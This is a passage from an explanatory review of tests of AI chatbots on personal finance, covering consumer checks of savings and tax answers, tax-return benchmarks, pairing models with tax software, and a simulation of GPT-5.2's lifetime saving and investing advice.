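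In *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin (2026) examines this kind of failure more closely. Jenkin, who writes about savings for the consumer group, questioned the free version of ChatGPT on 10 March 2026 and checked most of its rates against those from the data company Moneyfacts.

| What Jenkin checked | ChatGPT's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top instant-access savings rate | 4% to 4.5% | 5% |
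| Top instant-access cash ISA rate | Up to 4.39% | 4.55% |
| Rate on the Marcus savings account | 4.5% | 3.75% |
| Savings protected if a bank fails | £85,000 | £120,000 |

Someone who put £25,000 into the Marcus account because of that answer would earn about £188 a year less than they expected. The protection limit had risen on 1 December 2025, more than three months earlier, but ChatGPT repeated the old limit when Jenkin asked about it directly, and gave the new one only when asked for its source. That error would only lead a saver to spread money across more banks than necessary. The assumption that the scheme covers every provider was more dangerous.

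The broader suggestions were better than the figures. ChatGPT proposed putting £20,000 into a cash ISA and the remaining £5,000 into an account with Chase. Jenkin thought this a reasonable start, because the account that paid more than Chase, at 5%, accepted only up to £3,000. But ChatGPT didn't mention that Chase's 4.5% rate included a temporary bonus and would later fall to 2.25%.

Copilot and AI Overviews both made a more expensive mistake on tax, giving capital gains rates that had not applied since October 2024. For the saver on £45,000 with a £10,000 share gain, the old rates of 10% and 20% produce a bill of £873 instead of £1,363.80. Asked about tracing lost pensions, ChatGPT sent the user to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. That error wastes some time, but the user will soon discover it.

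Most of the questions said the user was in the UK, but Wilson deliberately left this out of one about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions. ChatGPT and Gemini both replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who relied on the shorter period might not mention an illness from last year, and the insurer could then refuse a claim. Requests for investment tips also got very American answers, and several omitted the standard advice to hold shares for at least five years.

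Errors like these are expected when a search returns old or foreign pages. Some of the sources were also poor. AI Overviews linked to an Instagram reel on how many ISAs a person can invest in, and to a YouTube video promoting shares. Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with an advertisement from a company that buys houses for cash, often below the market price.

The tools did better at asking for missing information. When researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit. Gemini and AI Overviews asked only for salary at first.

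A chatbot's good test result can also go out of date when government policy changes. Which? praised a Copilot answer on ISAs for its layout and for mentioning the "upcoming cut" to the cash ISA allowance. The government has since scrapped that cut, so the same answer would now contain an error.

### Explaining financial terms

Defining a financial term should be easier than stating a rate, because rates can change each April and the meaning of a term like compound interest doesn't. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) tested definitions written by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at the FCA. Each model wrote simple definitions of 241 terms, with an example for each. In most cases two FCA staff rated each definition and its example from 1 to 5 for accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and how well the example fitted.

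Over 90% of the ratings for both models were 4 or 5, but the detailed results from Ahmed and colleagues varied more. Between 82.2% and 96.3% of the accuracy ratings were 4 or 5, depending on the model and the prompt, and the figure for avoiding jargon fell as low as 72.9%. The prompt told the models to write as if for an eight-year-old. GPT-4's best definitions suited readers aged nine or ten, while the human-written originals suited readers aged 14 to 16. But simplifying also caused problems. One definition explained compound interest through money fruit, and another implied that the money on a debit card was magic.

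Both models date from 2023. GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4, which suggests the task was already easy, so current models will probably do at least as well. The result is very weak evidence of how chatbots handle questions whose answers change. A good definition also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the FCA's second pilot, adding a chatbot to ordinary written guidance did not help people choose the right savings account.

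### What the companies said

Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the rankings. If Gemini had correctly answered ten of 15 questions chosen at random from everything people ask about money, its true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, so its nine-point lead over ChatGPT on accuracy means little. Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026, on different questions and slightly different criteria, which is another reason not to choose a chatbot from these tables.

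The objection about sample size applies less to the individual errors. An expired tax rate is wrong no matter how many questions were tested, and Wilson picked these questions because many people search for the answers.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in the company's own tests with search switched on, but did not say whether those results were correct. Search was clearly running for some of the faulty answers, since the one on travel insurance cited American websites and another, on council tax, linked to a Reddit thread. Jenkin's exchange is better evidence for OpenAI's point, because ChatGPT found the right protection limit once it had to produce a source. Free users can switch on web search from a menu beside the text box, but a saver who gets a confident answer without it has no obvious reason to do so.

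Microsoft replied that Copilot links to its sources and is not intended to replace professional advice. That disclaimer is reasonable for a question about where to invest, but it is a weaker defence of a wrong capital gains tax rate, because the rate is published and nobody should need a professional to look it up. Perplexity did not comment.

These scores also reflect only one recorded reply to each question, a problem the companies could have pressed harder. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, as Jenkin found by repeating one on several occasions. A tool that spots the false ISA allowance four times in five would still fail a single test one time in five. Wilson accepts that the results are "just a snapshot", but argues to Rowe that if even one user in 20 gets such answers, the potential for harm is enormous. That is a good reason to take the errors seriously, but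 it doesn't show how likely an individual user is to get one.

The models also change quickly. In its reply to the 2025 test, OpenAI named GPT-5 as its latest default model. By March 2026 it referred Jenkin to GPT-5.3 Instant, and in its reply to the second test it mentioned GPT-5.5.

### American tests, and newer and paid models

VICE describes an older American test in which researchers at the Walter Bradley Center put 12 finance questions to four chatbots. ChatGPT-4o did best with 5 out of 12, and Gemini 2 did worst with 1.5. Both have long since had successors, so these scores should not count against the current versions.

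*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study with more favorable results. Researchers gave seven chatbots three invented households and judged the advice sound overall. All seven recommended that a retired couple withdraw 4% of their savings a year, a rule of thumb financial planners have used for decades. They agreed much less about how much a family should keep for emergencies. Claude suggested $37,500, about $10,000 more than the average of the others. The chatbots were most consistent where published advice already agreed, much as the British tools had been on equity release.

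The most useful recent figures come from *Artificial Authority*, a report published in September 2026 by Saturn, a UK firm that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 free and paid models and ran every question five times, which reduces the effect of chance. The results below are from Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The average leaves out one model that its developer had retired.

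| Models or questions | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Average of 17 current models | 43% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best overall (paid) | 61% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 18% |
| Easiest questions, all models | 54% |

These numbers look worse than those from Which?, but the marking was far stricter. To pass, a reply had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list, so a fully accurate answer could fail for omitting one warning. The FCA's markers would have given a slightly incomplete definition 4 out of 5 and counted it as a success.

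The reasons for failure are therefore more informative than the pass rate. Over half of the failed replies left something out: 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and out-of-date rules for 2.3%. Since 57% of all replies failed, about 32 in every 100 left something out, three or four invented a rule, about one relied on an old rule, and about 21 failed for other reasons.

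Some omissions are harmless, but a chatbot can also leave out the condition that makes a rule inapplicable to the person asking. Invented rules are rarer but can do serious damage. One model claimed that people can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times reporting. A borrower could believe this and build up arrears for years.

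Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that consumers cannot rely on general-purpose chatbots, and it decided what a complete answer had to contain. A more lenient list of required points would have raised every score, but it probably would not have removed the gap between paid and free models, since all of them were graded against the same list. 金融界 reports that newer models also generally did better than older ones. The free tools in the British consumer tests therefore fairly represent what many people use, but their results understate what the best paid models can do.

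Paying for a chatbot helped much less on complicated questions. On multi-part problems with precise figures and interacting tax rules, the average pass rate fell to 12%, and according to Randall, even Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of the time.

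## What happens when a rule must be applied to someone's own figures?

A chatbot can state every relevant tax rule correctly and still get someone's bill wrong. It has to sort the person's facts into the law's categories, find all the rules that cover them, apply those rules in the right order and calculate exactly. Most steps use the result of an earlier one, so a mistake near the start usually changes the final figure. That probably helps explain why even the best model in Saturn's test failed most of the multi-part questions.

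US income tax is the best-tested example, because a tax return has a correct figure on every line.

### One return, worked through

Suppose an unmarried American earned $48,925 in wages in 2025 and had no other income. Her employer withheld $2,600 in tax. She supports her mother, who has almost no income, and pays most of the cost of the home where her mother lives alone. Her federal return takes five steps:

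1. She files as head of household, a status with lower tax that single parents often use. The relative who qualifies someone for it normally has to live with them, but a dependent parent can live elsewhere.
2. The standard deduction for that status is $23,625, which leaves $25,300 of taxable income.
3. The tax on $25,300 is $2,699.
4. A $500 credit for supporting her mother reduces the tax to $2,199.
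5. Her employer withheld $2,600, so she gets a refund of $401.

The third step is easy to get slightly wrong. A head of household pays 10% on the first $17,000 of taxable income and 12% on the next part. Applying those percentages to $25,300 gives $1,700 + $996 = $2,696, which is $3 too low. Below $100,000 of taxable income, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires most filers to use a table that lists the tax at the middle of each $50 band. For incomes from $25,300 up to $25,350, that is the tax on $25,325, or $1,700 + $999 = $2,699, the figure in the IRS's *2025 Tax Table*. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Form 1040 Quick Tax Method*, a professional guide, tells preparers who use percentages to round the income to the middle of its band first.

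Whether someone can use the Tax Table alone depends on the types of income they have. Someone with qualified dividends or certain capital gains generally has to use a separate worksheet, as TaxSlayer's *Why doesn't the tax on my return line 16 match the Tax Table?* explains.

A $3 error hardly matters to the taxpayer, but a wrong decision about eligibility can. Suppose a chatbot decides that the mother does not count because she lives elsewhere. It then treats the daughter as single, with no dependants:

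| Step | Head of household (correct) | Single (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $48,925 | $48,925 |
| Standard deduction | $23,625 | $15,750 |
| Taxable income | $25,300 | $33,175 |
| Tax from the table | $2,699 | $3,743 |
| Credit for her mother | $500 | $0 |
| Tax after credit | $2,199 | $3,743 |
| Result after withholding | $401 refund | $1,143 to pay |

One wrong decision costs her $1,544. Every calculation in the right-hand column is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

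Wrongly claiming the $500 credit can also be expensive. Someone who does so through reckless or intentional disregard of the rules cannot claim it for two years, even if they otherwise qualify, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule 8812 (Form 1040)*.

### The first test of whole returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI models on 51 invented federal returns for the 2024 tax year. The cases were fairly simple, with income from sources such as wages, self-employment and interest, and no state taxes. The models received every necessary fact in a labelled field, so they did not have to read documents or interview anyone. They had to fill in the main tax form, Form 1040, and any other forms it required.

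Under strict scoring, a return counted as correct only if every scored line matched the expected figure exactly. Lenient scoring allowed each line to be off by up to $5. Each model attempted every return four times at each of five reasoning settings, and the table shows its best score on each measure.

| Model | Returns correct (strict) | Returns correct (lenient) | Lines correct |
|---|---|---|---|
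| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 77% |

In the same work, 81% of lines were right but only 32% of returns were. One early mistake can make several later lines wrong, as in the head of household example. If a return had 20 scored lines and each had an independent 81% chance of being right, fewer than 2% of returns would be perfect. The actual share was much higher because the errors clustered in some returns.

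More time to reason helped some models but not others. Claude Opus 4 got 8% of tax returns right at its lowest reasoning setting and 27% at its second highest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed between 28% and 32% at every setting. The models were also inconsistent, so the more times a model attempted each return, the smaller the share it got right on every attempt.

Bock and colleagues describe three kinds of error:

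- Tax tables: The models often applied percentages instead of looking up the tax. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 gave $2,789, while the 2024 table gives $2,792. This accounts for much of the gap between the strict and lenient scores.
- Calculation: Most attempted returns contained a calculation error. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out a health insurance credit using a poverty line of $15,060 instead of $14,580.
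- Eligibility: The models regularly failed on the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit, a payment for lower earners, because both have complicated conditions.

These categories overlap. In the insurance calculation, the model used $15,060, the official poverty line for 2024, but the 2024 form uses the line for 2023. This is as much a failure to find the right rule as a calculation error.

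Using the tax-bracket percentages instead of the tax table can produce an error large enough to fail even the lenient test. For a single filer with $50,000 of taxable income in 2025, the percentages give $5,914, which is $6 less than the table amount of $5,920, according to ustax.tools' *IRS Tax Tables 2025*.

All four authors worked for Column Tax, which built one of the conventional tax programs the paper says are still necessary. They took the cases from the company's own tests, and its software verified the answers. They had a clear commercial interest, but they published the cases and code, so anyone can check a disputed line against the official forms.

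### How the newest models do

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report the latest scores on this benchmark, using its returns for the 2025 tax year. The table shows the share of returns each model completed correctly.

| Model | Strict, no web search | Strict, with web search | Lenient, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 76% |
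| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 64% |

Without search, these models look only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did a year earlier. But the newer set includes state returns as well as federal ones, so the years are not directly comparable. The law had also changed. The IRS lists new rules for 2025, including ones on the child tax credit and the deduction for state and local taxes. These changes may be why web search helped GPT-6 so much. GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 with search differ by about one return.

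Chatbots are still weak at long calculations. Han and colleagues found that errors by GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, were concentrated in figures that depended on long chains of other figures. The longest chain in the forms had 30 steps. Even if a model got each step right 99% of the time, it would get a 30-step calculation right only about 74% of the time.

Real taxpayers also forget to mention things, and DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University, includes this problem. Each of its 55 invented cases for 2025 leaves out some facts, which the model has to get from a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked. The model can also consult a collection of IRS guidance. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field right (64.0% of cases), and Claude Fable 5.1 most often got the final outcome right (81.8%).

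No model got more than 64.0% of its returns fully correct, so at least 17.8% of Fable's returns had the right outcome but an error elsewhere. A taxpayer who checked only the refund against a trusted figure would miss these errors. Opus 5.5's mistakes were concentrated in a few areas, and its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average.

Choosing the right rules can now be harder for a model than doing the sums. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) covers research questions, mostly on corporate tax, and gives models a calculator and access to legal sources. The best score was 88% on numbers and calculations, 73% on forms and filings, and 71% on disputes and on which rules and rulings take priority. These scores include partial credit, and no model got every required point right on even half the questions.

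Some studies report accuracy above 90%, but they use a much looser standard. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave models the relevant law and 91 short tax cases, and accepted any answer within 10% of the correct figure. GPT-5 mini passed 96.7% of the cases. On a bill of $6,621, an answer could be off by $662 and still pass. With a tolerance of 1%, the model's score fell to 87.9%.

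### German exams and Chinese tax practice

Tests outside the US also suggest that models are better at recalling rules than at applying them, though the models tested are older. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SteuerEx, made up of 115 questions from German university tax law exams. Another language model marked the answers, awarding part marks for each legal point as an examiner would. The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, earned 39% of the marks. A model the researchers had trained specifically on German tax law earned 28%.

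DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on the fundamentals of tax law, where students averaged 57%, but only 32% on income tax, where students averaged 63%. The income tax questions combine legal argument with calculation. The paper concludes that the student average was higher than every model's score in every subject, but DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on fundamentals. The comparison is rough because it pools exams with different marking schemes, and SteuerEx has only four income tax questions.

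The marks also depend partly on judgement. When three people with tax law backgrounds graded the same 20 legal points, they all agreed on only three. Two of the authors work for DATEV, which sells software to German tax advisers.

In China, *TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on about 7,300 items from 14 datasets. The tasks included reciting tax law, calculating payments and planning how a company could reduce its tax. In one planning case, the company postpones a repair so that it no longer counts as major and the whole cost can be deducted at once. A full answer must include the reasoning, as well as the deduction and the tax bill before and after the change.

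ERNIE-3.5, a Chinese model from 2024, had the highest overall score. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.667 for recalling rules, 0.475 for applying them and 0.169 for the calculation and planning tasks. The decline probably overstates the difference in ability. Hu and colleagues scored recall by how closely the wording resembled the reference text, so a recited law with one wrong rate could still score well, while a calculated payment had to match exactly.

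### Mistakes in the answer keys

Reference answers in tax tests can be wrong, as in the European regulatory questions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 of the 300 reference answers in another US benchmark, RuleArena Tax. Those 27 did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a line would otherwise be negative. Correcting them could raise or lower a model's score by up to nine percentage points.

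Vals AI's *TaxEval* (2026), a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, also appears to contain a mistake. One example concerns a married couple with $300,000 of other income in 2023, who also received $20,000 of taxable bond interest and made a $40,000 profit on a collectible artwork. The TaxEval page gives $18,280 as the correct tax on this investment income, which includes 28% on the artwork profit. But 28% is the maximum rate for collectibles, and the couple's income falls in the 24% bracket. They therefore owe 24% on the full $60,000, plus a 3.8% investment tax, which comes to $14,400 + $2,280 = $16,680. A model that gave this correct answer would be marked wrong.

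The best model on TaxEval scores 80%, only six points more than a GPT-4o model from 2024. Errors in the answer key could partly explain why scores have stopped rising.

### Leaving the sums to tax software

Conventional tax software applies fixed rules and looks up the tax table the same way every time. A common proposal is to combine it with a chatbot, which would talk to the taxpayer, read their documents and record the facts in a structured form, such as "filing status: head of household; wages: $48,925". The software would then calculate the return, and the chatbot could explain the result.

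Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, built a system that combines a language model with a rule engine. They used real tax penalties to estimate the cost of its errors, and estimated that using the best version would cost well below real-world averages. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found that combining a model with a rule engine worked better than using the model alone when the researchers changed the rules or the data. Such changes matter because a test's original cases and answers may have been in a model's training data.

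A model can also help write the tax software. Han and colleagues had models turn each line of a tax form into a small piece of code. They ran the code on worked returns, compared every line with the expected figure, and asked the model to rewrite any piece that gave a wrong result. Then they tested the finished program on separate returns. GPT-6's program completed all of them correctly, and the best programs from Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 completed 95% and 92.5% correctly. No program from Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model, completed any return correctly.

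GPT-6 with web search scored 66% and its program scored 100%, but the two scores may not cover the same returns. The paper describes 51 test cases, but the percentages for models working directly are consistent with a total of 50 returns, and those for the programs with 40. The test returns also ran only about 73% of the programs' branches, the alternative paths that code takes for different circumstances, so a perfect score does not show that the remaining paths are correct.

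Software can also repeat one mistake across many returns. A program written by GPT-5.5 got only 35% of the 2024 returns right, mainly because one formula miscalculated refunds. Even human-written code can be wrong. In a sample of 50 formulas, Han and colleagues found one in the reference program that gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

### Errors that tax software cannot catch

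If a chatbot enters the woman in the worked example as single, the software will use the correct table and calculate a bill of $1,143. Using the chatbot with the software removes the $3 error but leaves the $1,544 one. The software may reject a blank field or an impossible combination of answers, but "single" is a valid entry. It can catch the mistake only if it also asks whether she supports a parent.

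The chatbot can also misread the documents. When micro1, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested models on tax preparation, the models got the source data right only about half the time, and about one in five of their final values was correct. Better calculation would make more of the final values correct, but the software would still often start from the wrong data.

Taxpayers may also contradict themselves. Sadowski and Chudziak added conflicting statements to their tax cases, such as that a couple filed both jointly and separately. Although the models were instructed to give no figure if they could not determine the answer, the four most accurate models still gave the answer to the original, consistent case 63% to 76% of the time, without indicating that anything was wrong. They almost never gave that answer when a necessary figure, such as income, was missing. A model can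 use either of two conflicting statements to finish the calculation, whereas a missing number interrupts it.

Sadowski and Chudziak got better results with a separate check that asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported a contradiction in no more than 5.5% of the original cases. This check needs only one extra request to the model and could run before any figures reach the tax software.

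It worked much less well for conflicts about dependants, catching only 30% to 59% of them. Some of these were not strict contradictions, because a taxpayer can have a child who does not meet the legal tests for a dependant. Resolving them requires also asking how old the child is, where the child lives and who provides the support.

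## Is a chatbot's saving and investing advice sound?

Researchers judge financial advice against economic theory or professionals' recommendations, or by how the investments later performed. They use these methods because a plan for saving and investing can't be checked line by line the way a tax return can.

Chatbot advice can be judged against theory, professional advice or later performance, but each can mislead. Theory gives exact recommendations only after assuming how much a person dislikes risk and how stocks will behave. Professionals have their own biases. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked advisers how much hypothetical investors should put at risk. The answers broadly agreed with portfolio theory, but they also reflected the advisers' own characteristics and investments. Hornuf, Streich and Töllich,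 in *Making GenAI Smarter*, compared seven language models with professional advisers, but a model that matched advisers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Later performance can make a reckless portfolio look good while markets rise.

### Life cycle theory

Life cycle theory is the standard economic account of how people should save and invest over a lifetime. It assumes that an extra $1,000 helps someone more in a lean year than in a good one. People should therefore keep their spending fairly steady as their income rises and falls, which means saving while they work and spending those savings in retirement. They should keep some savings accessible in case they lose their job. They should also diversify, because betting on one company adds risk without raising their expected return.

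Most people should also hold less in stocks as they get older. In a simple textbook version of the theory, the best amount to hold is a fixed fraction of everything a person has, including the pay they have yet to earn:

fraction in stocks = (expected stock return − safe return) / (γ × σ²)

σ measures how much stock returns vary from year to year, and γ measures how much the person dislikes risk. With σ at 20%, γ at 5.3, and stocks returning 6.4 percentage points more than safe savings, the fraction is 0.064 / (5.3 × 0.04), or about 30%.

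Suppose a 30-year-old has $100,000 saved and future pay worth $900,000 today, and the target is to hold 30% of the total in stocks. That is $300,000, which is more than they have saved, so all their savings should go into stocks. By 60, they have $800,000 saved and future pay worth $200,000. The target is still $300,000, but that is now about 38% of their savings.

The theory's answer depends heavily on its assumptions. In the same example, if γ is 3 instead of 5.3, the 60-year-old should hold 67% in stocks. Nobody can measure γ precisely for one person, so the theory is more useful for identifying bad plans than for choosing between two reasonable ones.

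### A simulated lifetime of advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used this theory to judge advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. After removing unusable responses, they had messages from 952 people. The descriptions averaged 43 words and only 34% included a dollar amount, which is far less detail than a researcher writing test questions would normally supply.

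The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22, when they had no savings, to age 89. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The software picked messages at random from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any figures with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 replied in no more than 200 words.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment: cash and bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency.
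4. The simulation drew pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, using patterns from US data, and carried the new balances into the next year.

One simulated 26-year-old had an after-tax income of $62,223 and savings of $24,380. The messages picked for that year were about how to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of essential spending in cash, investing 15% to 25% of gross pay and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for cash and bonds, and $12,445 for diversified stock funds.

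### Where the advice agreed with the theory

The researchers compared the advice with what respondents were already doing. They looked at the effect of following it once, using each respondent's own messages and finances, and the effect of following it every year for life. The equity share is the percentage of savings held in stocks.

| | Respondents now | Following the advice once | Following it every year |
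|---|---|---|---|
| People who own stocks | About two-thirds | 5 to 10 points higher | Nearly everyone |
| Average equity share | About 30% | About 5 points higher | Up to 40 points higher |
| People with under $10,000 | Over 20% in every age group | Fewer in every age group | Almost nobody by age 30 |

In the lifetime simulation, the equity share under GPT-5.2's advice averaged about 65% and fell after age 45, in line with the theory. Respondents' own equity shares stayed flat or rose until 55. GPT-5.2 also raised the need for accessible savings without being prompted. The subject appeared in 84% of its replies but only 6% of respondents' messages.

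The advice also changed sensibly with what people wrote. When they mentioned worries about the economy, the recommended saving rate was about 4 percentage points higher and the equity share 2 points lower. When they mentioned financial hardship, the saving rate was about 10 points lower.

Most of the money in stocks went into diversified funds. By retirement, about 35% of the simulated people owned some individual stocks and half owned assets such as gold or cryptocurrency, but these holdings averaged only 2% to 3% of their savings. This matters because language models are less reliable at picking stocks. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Their stock recommendations contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information, though the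 models could beat the market with enough guidance and supervision. Buying a broad index fund doesn't require current information about individual companies.

### Where it departed from the theory

GPT-5.2 did worse when good advice required more than a familiar rule. About 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the amounts were multiples of $5,000. A round number is easy to remember, and saving 20% instead of 18.7% does little harm. Its retirement rule matters more. Over 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, but the researchers' life cycle model almost never recommended withdrawing so little.

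All seven chatbots in the University of Georgia test recommended the 4% rule. According to life cycle theory, retirees who follow it spend too little. But the researchers' model assumes that nobody lives past 90 or wants to leave money to their children. A retiree who might live longer or want to leave them money has a good reason to withdraw less.

Advice after a job loss is harder to defend. Simulated income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion. In the life cycle model, spending barely fell, because people drew on their savings until they found work. People following GPT-5.2 usually had savings too, and it had advised them to build an emergency fund, but it didn't advise them to use enough of that fund after they lost their jobs. The same thing happened when the researchers included the person's full financial details in the message.

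GPT-5.2's advice also let portfolios drift from their targets. For example, someone who wants 60% of their savings in stocks might have $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. If stocks rise 25% and bonds stay flat, stocks make up about 65% of the portfolio, and returning to 60% means moving $6,000 into bonds. GPT-5.2's advice left almost all of this drift in place, while an earlier study found that real households left about half. The advice tended to cover where new savings should go but not what the person already owned. After a long rise in the market, someone following it could be taking much more risk than they had planned.

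The advice also called for an unusually high amount of saving. Choukhmane and colleagues worked out which preferences would make GPT-5.2's recommendations the best choice in their model. The implied risk aversion (γ) was ordinary, at 5.3, but the implied discount factor was 1.034. The discount factor measures how much a person values next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, and it is normally below 1 because most people care somewhat more about the present. At 1.034, wellbeing 30 years from now counts about 2.7 times as much as wellbeing today.

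The researchers suggest that high targets may be useful if people tend to miss them. Someone told to save 20% of their pay might manage 12%, which could be about right. The simulation can't test this, because everyone in it saves the full 20%.

### Better prompts and newer models

Some of these problems came from what people wrote in their prompts. The researchers also tried a structured prompt with the person's age, income, employment and balances, the returns to expect, and an instruction to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in life cycle planning. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 used fewer round numbers and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss. The implied discount factor fell to 0.99.

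Few savers would write such a prompt, and part of the improvement came from telling the model what to aim for. For example, the prompt stated that the person did not care about leaving an inheritance, which is a good reason to spend more in retirement. But people can easily give their balances, say whether they want to leave an inheritance, and mention any emergency fund they are willing to use.

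Portfolios still drifted with the structured prompt, even though it included a direct question about whether to move money between investments. A saver probably can't rely on a chatbot to bring up rebalancing and would do better to set a target mix and check the portfolio against it once a year, or to buy a fund that rebalances automatically.

The researchers repeated the simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. Both gave the same broadly good advice with the same weaknesses, and their implied discount factors were 1.054 and 1.032. The strongest paid models may do better. The study did not test GPT-6, and it ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting to imitate what most ChatGPT users get.

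The figures in a single answer are also imprecise. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended equity share typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), and recommended annual spending by $3,220. Translating the same reply five times produced much smaller differences, so most of the variation came from GPT-5.2 writing different advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that the person's stated attitude to risk can change the answer more, by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average.

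### Who gets which advice

The researchers then reran the simulation using messages from one group of respondents at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns stayed the same in every run, so any difference in wealth came from the messages and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

| Whose messages | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions, compared with those who got all five right | 4.1% lower ($46,000) | Less in stocks |
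| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower ($100,000) | Lower saving |
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower ($60,000) | Less in stocks |

The percentages don't exactly match the dollar amounts, probably because the researchers measured them on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the richest people.

Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of what men and women wrote from the effect of how the model responded to their gender. They took the 83% of message sets that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. They could then compare the model's responses to the same messages under both labels, and its responses to men's and women's messages under the same label.

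Messages written by women lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points, regardless of the label. The label "I am a woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. So about two-thirds of the 1.5-point gap came from what people wrote, and one-third came from how the model responded to the label. These are effects on one year's advice, so the same split can't be applied directly to the $60,000.

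Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe savings products. A chatbot that recommends fewer stocks to someone who asks about safe savings may be answering the question. The effect of the gender label is harder to justify, because nothing else about the person had changed. The model may be inferring how much risk someone wants from their gender instead of asking them.

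The researchers found no clear effect from adding a label for race. They point out that developers may have trained models to ignore explicit statements like "I am Black", so the result doesn't rule out different treatment based on names or dialect.

Evidence on whether other models advise men and women differently is mixed. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found no gender discrimination. But Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study of 33 models by Foltyn and Olsson that found an average gender gap of 1.8 percentage points in the recommended equity share.

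### How recommended portfolios performed

The other common test measures what a recommended portfolio would have earned. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023) compared GPT-4's portfolios for four invented American investors with those from the automated service of a US advisory firm that managed more than $50 billion. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the portfolio's value fluctuates, so a higher number means more return for the risk.

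| Investor | Monthly return, GPT-4 | Monthly return, adviser | Sharpe ratio, GPT-4 | Sharpe ratio, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, high risk tolerance | 0.73% | 0.48% | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Aged 30, low risk tolerance | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Aged 60, high risk tolerance | 0.45% | 0.17% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Aged 60, low risk tolerance | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

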